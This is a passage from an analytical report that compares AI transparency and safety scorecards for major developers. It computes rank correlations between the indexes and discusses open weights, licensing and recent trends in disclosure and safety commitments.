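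Open weights do seem to help with one kind of transparency. Wan and colleagues gave all five open developers at least 75% of the points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Among the closed developers, Writer also got 75%, Anthropic got 25%, and the other six got none. This makes sense, because anyone who downloads an open model can see much of this information, so its developer has little reason to withhold it.

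DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, but they got no points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for usage data, the model's impact or monitoring after release. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, which explains some of this, but both companies also run their own chatbots and could report on those. Open weights don't imply open code either, since IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code for training and running its model.

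### Is releasing a model a merit?

Both leaderboards give developers more points for releasing more. Some safety researchers think that releasing a powerful model's weights, or the research behind it, can make the world less safe.

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can only find problems in systems they can inspect. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think that systems with public training data are safer because anyone can audit them. Their example is the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because its training data was public, researchers were able to find misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes in it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suspect that companies cite safety mainly to hide existing harms and avoid lawsuits over their data. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that "secret is safer", arguing that closed systems hide mistakes and hinder regulators.

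The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If the model turns out to be good at helping criminals break into computer systems, its developer can't recall downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off. AI Lab Watch gives points for preparing to protect weights from state hackers, a precaution that makes no sense for weights anyone can download. Publishing training methods raises a separate worry, that it helps everyone build more capable models sooner and leaves less time to make them safe.

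Artificial Analysis credits releases such as DeepSeek R1 with accelerating progress by showing others how to build similar models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would see that as a drawback. The company acknowledges that safety can be a reason to withhold information, and says it doesn't presume an ideal score on its index, but readers of a leaderboard will probably still assume that a higher position is better.

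The case for auditing is mostly about data and documentation, while the worry about misuse is mostly about weights. A developer could therefore address both to some extent by publishing its data and keeping its weights closed. It would lose only four of the 18 points in the Artificial Analysis rubric, so if it released everything else it could still score 78 out of 100. However, a rival with enough computing power could use the data and code to train a similar model, so this compromise does little to address concerns about the pace of progress.

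The two goals conflict more directly over licenses. The license for BLOOMZ's weights forbids certain harmful uses, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that such licenses add a layer of safety. Yet the European index gives full marks only for OSI-approved licenses, and the OSI doesn't approve licenses that restrict what people may use the software for. Artificial Analysis reserves its top license score for models "without meaningful limitations". A developer that tries to prevent misuse through its license therefore loses points on both.

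Neither leaderboard adjusts for a model's capabilities. Releasing the weights of a small Dutch chatbot earns the same credit as releasing those of a leading model, although the argument about irreversible harm is weak for the chatbot and much stronger for the leading model.

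## Where the scorecards agree and where they diverge

Stanford's transparency index and the safety scorecards put roughly the same companies at the top, at least among the large developers they all rate, but they agree much less about the other companies.

### How closely the rankings match

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same companies match. It is 1 if the order is identical, -1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The most common version is Spearman's:

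1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Because the differences are squared, one company whose ranks differ by three places counts as much as nine companies whose ranks differ by one.

Eight companies appear in both Stanford's 2025 index and FLI's Summer 2026 index. The table ranks them from 1 to 8 on each.

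| Company | Stanford | FLI | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. Shuffling one of the lists at random would produce a match this good only once or twice in a hundred tries.

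The two indexes agree mostly about the top three. Both put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of the other five companies, but the correlation among those five is only 0.20. Without DeepSeek, the overall correlation would rise to 0.93.

These correlations, like the others below, are original calculations from the published scores. With so few companies, they are rough.

| Compared with Stanford's 2025 index | Shared companies | Σd² | Correlation |
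|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, Summer 2026 | 8 | 18 | 0.79 |
| FLI, Winter 2025 | 7 | 16 | 0.71 |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 6 | 16 | 0.54 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 6 | 6 | 0.83 |

FLI's Winter 2025 edition is closer in date to Stanford's index than the Summer edition is, but it doesn't match it better. (Its lower places come from the rank changes in FLI's Summer report and The Independent's report that Alibaba came just behind DeepSeek.) Mistral wasn't in the Winter edition. For the same seven companies, the Summer edition's correlation with Stanford's index is 0.75, so the two editions match it about equally well. The largest gap with Stanford was over xAI in the winter, when FLI ranked it fourth of eight, and over DeepSeek in the summer.

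The SaferAI correlation is the weakest, and randomly ordering the companies would produce one at least as strong about one time in seven. It depends heavily on Amazon, which ranks third of the six shared companies at Stanford and fifth at SaferAI. Without Amazon, the correlation is 0.70, the same as for SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which ranked the other five companies in the same order.

Those five are the only companies that all four scorecards rate:

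| Company | Stanford | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last, and differ only on the order of the three companies in between. This agreement depends on the date, since FLI's previous edition ranked xAI ahead of Meta.

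The openness leaderboards are harder to include because they rate models and leave out most of the closed ones. Five companies have a model in both Stanford's index and the European Open Source AI Index. Comparing the two indexes using DeepSeek R1, Granite 4.0, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen gives a correlation of 0.80. Only four of those companies are also in FLI's index, and the correlation between their openness scores and safety grades is exactly 0, though four companies are too few to establish much.

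### Companies that the safety scorecards leave out

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do not rate IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the top three companies on Stanford's index. FLI chooses companies mainly for having the most capable models, and these three sell smaller models to businesses. The correlations between Stanford's index and the safety scorecards therefore cover only companies that scored 46 or less on Stanford's index.

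The correlation would rise from 0.79 to 0.92 if FLI graded the three missing companies and put them at the top in Stanford's order, and it would fall to about -0.28 if FLI put them at the bottom in the same order. The actual figure would probably be somewhere in between. IBM got all five of Stanford's points on risks, and Wan and colleagues found that it was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. But that is little evidence of how IBM would handle a model capable of serious harm, and IBM may never build one.

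Other scorecards also cover companies missing from Stanford's index. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere have SaferAI ratings but declined to take part in Stanford's index. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, answered FLI's survey but did not reply to Stanford. Readers therefore can't use these scorecards to compare, for example, Microsoft's transparency with its safety practice.

### DeepSeek, Google and xAI

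DeepSeek ranks higher at Stanford than at FLI because it publishes a lot about how it builds its models. It got four of Stanford's nine points for computing power, behind only IBM and Writer, by disclosing how long training took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware and how it divided computing power among its teams. It also got three of the four points for information about the model, but two of the ten for risks and safeguards built into the model. FLI gives little credit for engineering details and failed DeepSeek in four of its six domains.

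DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators in Stanford's index, and Alibaba scored on only three that DeepSeek missed. Yet FLI ranks Alibaba higher, with an overall score of 0.87 against DeepSeek's 0.47. One reason is that FLI, unlike Stanford, counts how models perform on safety tests, and its reviewers found Alibaba's results better than expected.

Google's rank depends on what a scorecard counts. It scored 41 to OpenAI's 35 on Stanford's index, but on the ten risk and safeguard indicators it got three points to OpenAI's seven. Google made up the difference on other topics, such as data acquisition, where it led by four points to one. So on the topics FLI cares about most, Stanford's data put OpenAI ahead of Google, as FLI does.

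SaferAI puts Google below Meta, unlike the other three. Stelling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also credit safety research and model cards. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is only one percentage point (21% for Meta and 20% for Google). The larger disagreement is with AI Lab Watch, which gave Google about 20% and Meta 5%.

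xAI tied for last at Stanford and got none of the ten points on risks and safeguards. But in July 2025 AI Lab Watch gave it 28% for sharing information on risks, third of seven companies and more than twice Google's 13%. That category supplied most of xAI's overall score of 3%. The two results are not a direct contradiction, since Stanford scored what xAI had published about one model, Grok 3, and AI Lab Watch rated the company.

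Timing may also explain some of the disagreement about xAI. Stanford gave it no point for disclosing risk thresholds, while SaferAI gave it 50% for stating how many deaths or how much damage it wants to prevent. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, when Stanford's first round of scoring was already under way. xAI later fell from fourth to seventh in FLI's ranking, in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey.

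### Is the agreement independent?

If four groups reach similar conclusions separately, each makes the others more credible. These groups did not work entirely separately. FLI's Summer 2026 index uses material from all three of the others:

- SaferAI supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks domain and shared its underlying evidence.
- AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research feeds into one of the four existential safety indicators.
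- The Stanford center behind the transparency index also produces two of the safety benchmarks in the current harms domain.

The link to SaferAI is the closest. An indicator sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025 scores companies in percentages under SaferAI's headings, such as whether a company justifies leaving out certain risks. In the Summer 2026 edition, FLI's reviewers did all the scoring themselves. They used the same criteria but reached a different order, with Google's framework above Meta's.

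The borrowing doesn't explain why FLI's ranking is similar to Stanford's. Without the safety frameworks domain, FLI's top five among the eight shared companies would stay in the same order. DeepSeek and xAI might swap places, which would raise the correlation with Stanford's ranking to 0.88.

A bigger problem is that all four scorecards depend on what companies choose to disclose. A secretive company will tend to score badly on all of them, so the scorecards would agree to some extent even if secrecy had nothing to do with safety.

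Companies' willingness to engage shows how strong this effect could be. Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports for Stanford, and Anthropic and DeepSeek discussed their draft scores at length. Of the eight companies that both indexes cover, these five scored highest with Stanford. The five companies that answered FLI's survey also ranked in its top five. DeepSeek, the company on which the two indexes disagree most, is the only one that engaged with Stanford but not with FLI. Engaging may raise a company's score, or companies with more to show may be more willing to engage. Either way, both rankings may partly reflect companies' willingness to answer outsiders' questions.

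FLI's current harms domain is the best available test of whether the agreement reflects more than disclosure, because it relies heavily on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. It matches Stanford's ranking best of the six domains, with a correlation of about 0.91 after adjusting for ties, whereas it should match poorly if the agreement came only from disclosure. FLI's information sharing domain, which seems much closer to Stanford's index in subject, has a correlation of only 0.75. This suggests that more transparent companies also have safer models, but the evidence is weak because the grades are coarse, there are only eight companies, and a company's general reputation may have influenced reviewers.

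### Is transparency declining?

The average score on Stanford's index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the previous year's progress has reversed. But the two averages cover different sets of companies and mostly different questions.

The change of companies accounts for most of the drop. Four companies were new in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), and they averaged 21.5. The five that left had averaged somewhere in the 60s. Nine companies were in both editions, and their average fell by only five or six points. (The exact figure depends on AI21 Labs, whose score fell by less than ten points according to Stanford CRFM.)

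Even that smaller drop partly reflects who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, though its flagship also changed from an open model to a closed one. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, the average score fell by less than two points.

That small change combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, and Google, Amazon and AI21 Labs smaller amounts. "Most companies became less transparent" is therefore a fairer summary than "transparency fell by 17 points", though it too is uncertain because the indicators changed.

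The strongest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs used to publish the size of its training data and no longer does. Meta described the kinds of content that Llama 2 should refuse to produce, but published neither a similar description nor a technical report for Llama 4.

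The longer trend is more encouraging, as the six companies included in all three editions scored on average about seven points higher in 2025 than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

FLI also reports a retreat, but in safety commitments. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. This would not necessarily lower a company's score on Stanford's index, because a company can get the point for disclosing its thresholds whether or not it promises to stop at them. Some companies also published longer frameworks during the same period, so disclosure can improve while commitments weaken.

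FLI's grades moved in the same direction. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, four companies' overall grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. FLI's editions are easier to compare than Stanford's because FLI kept all 35 of its earlier indicators. But it also added two, on safety incidents and military use, and these could have lowered some grades even if the companies hadn't changed.

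Between July and December 2025, none of SaferAI's scores for the five companies above changed by more than two points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in 2024, but those first ratings also counted research papers and model cards. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

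Companies have begun to disclose more about how they protect their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were keeping the commitment to protect weights. In Stanford's 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures. The two groups of companies differ, so these figures don't measure a trend, but Wan and colleagues say that the index itself led some companies to disclose more. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, got the point for disclosing security measures, although it doesn't show how strong those measures are.
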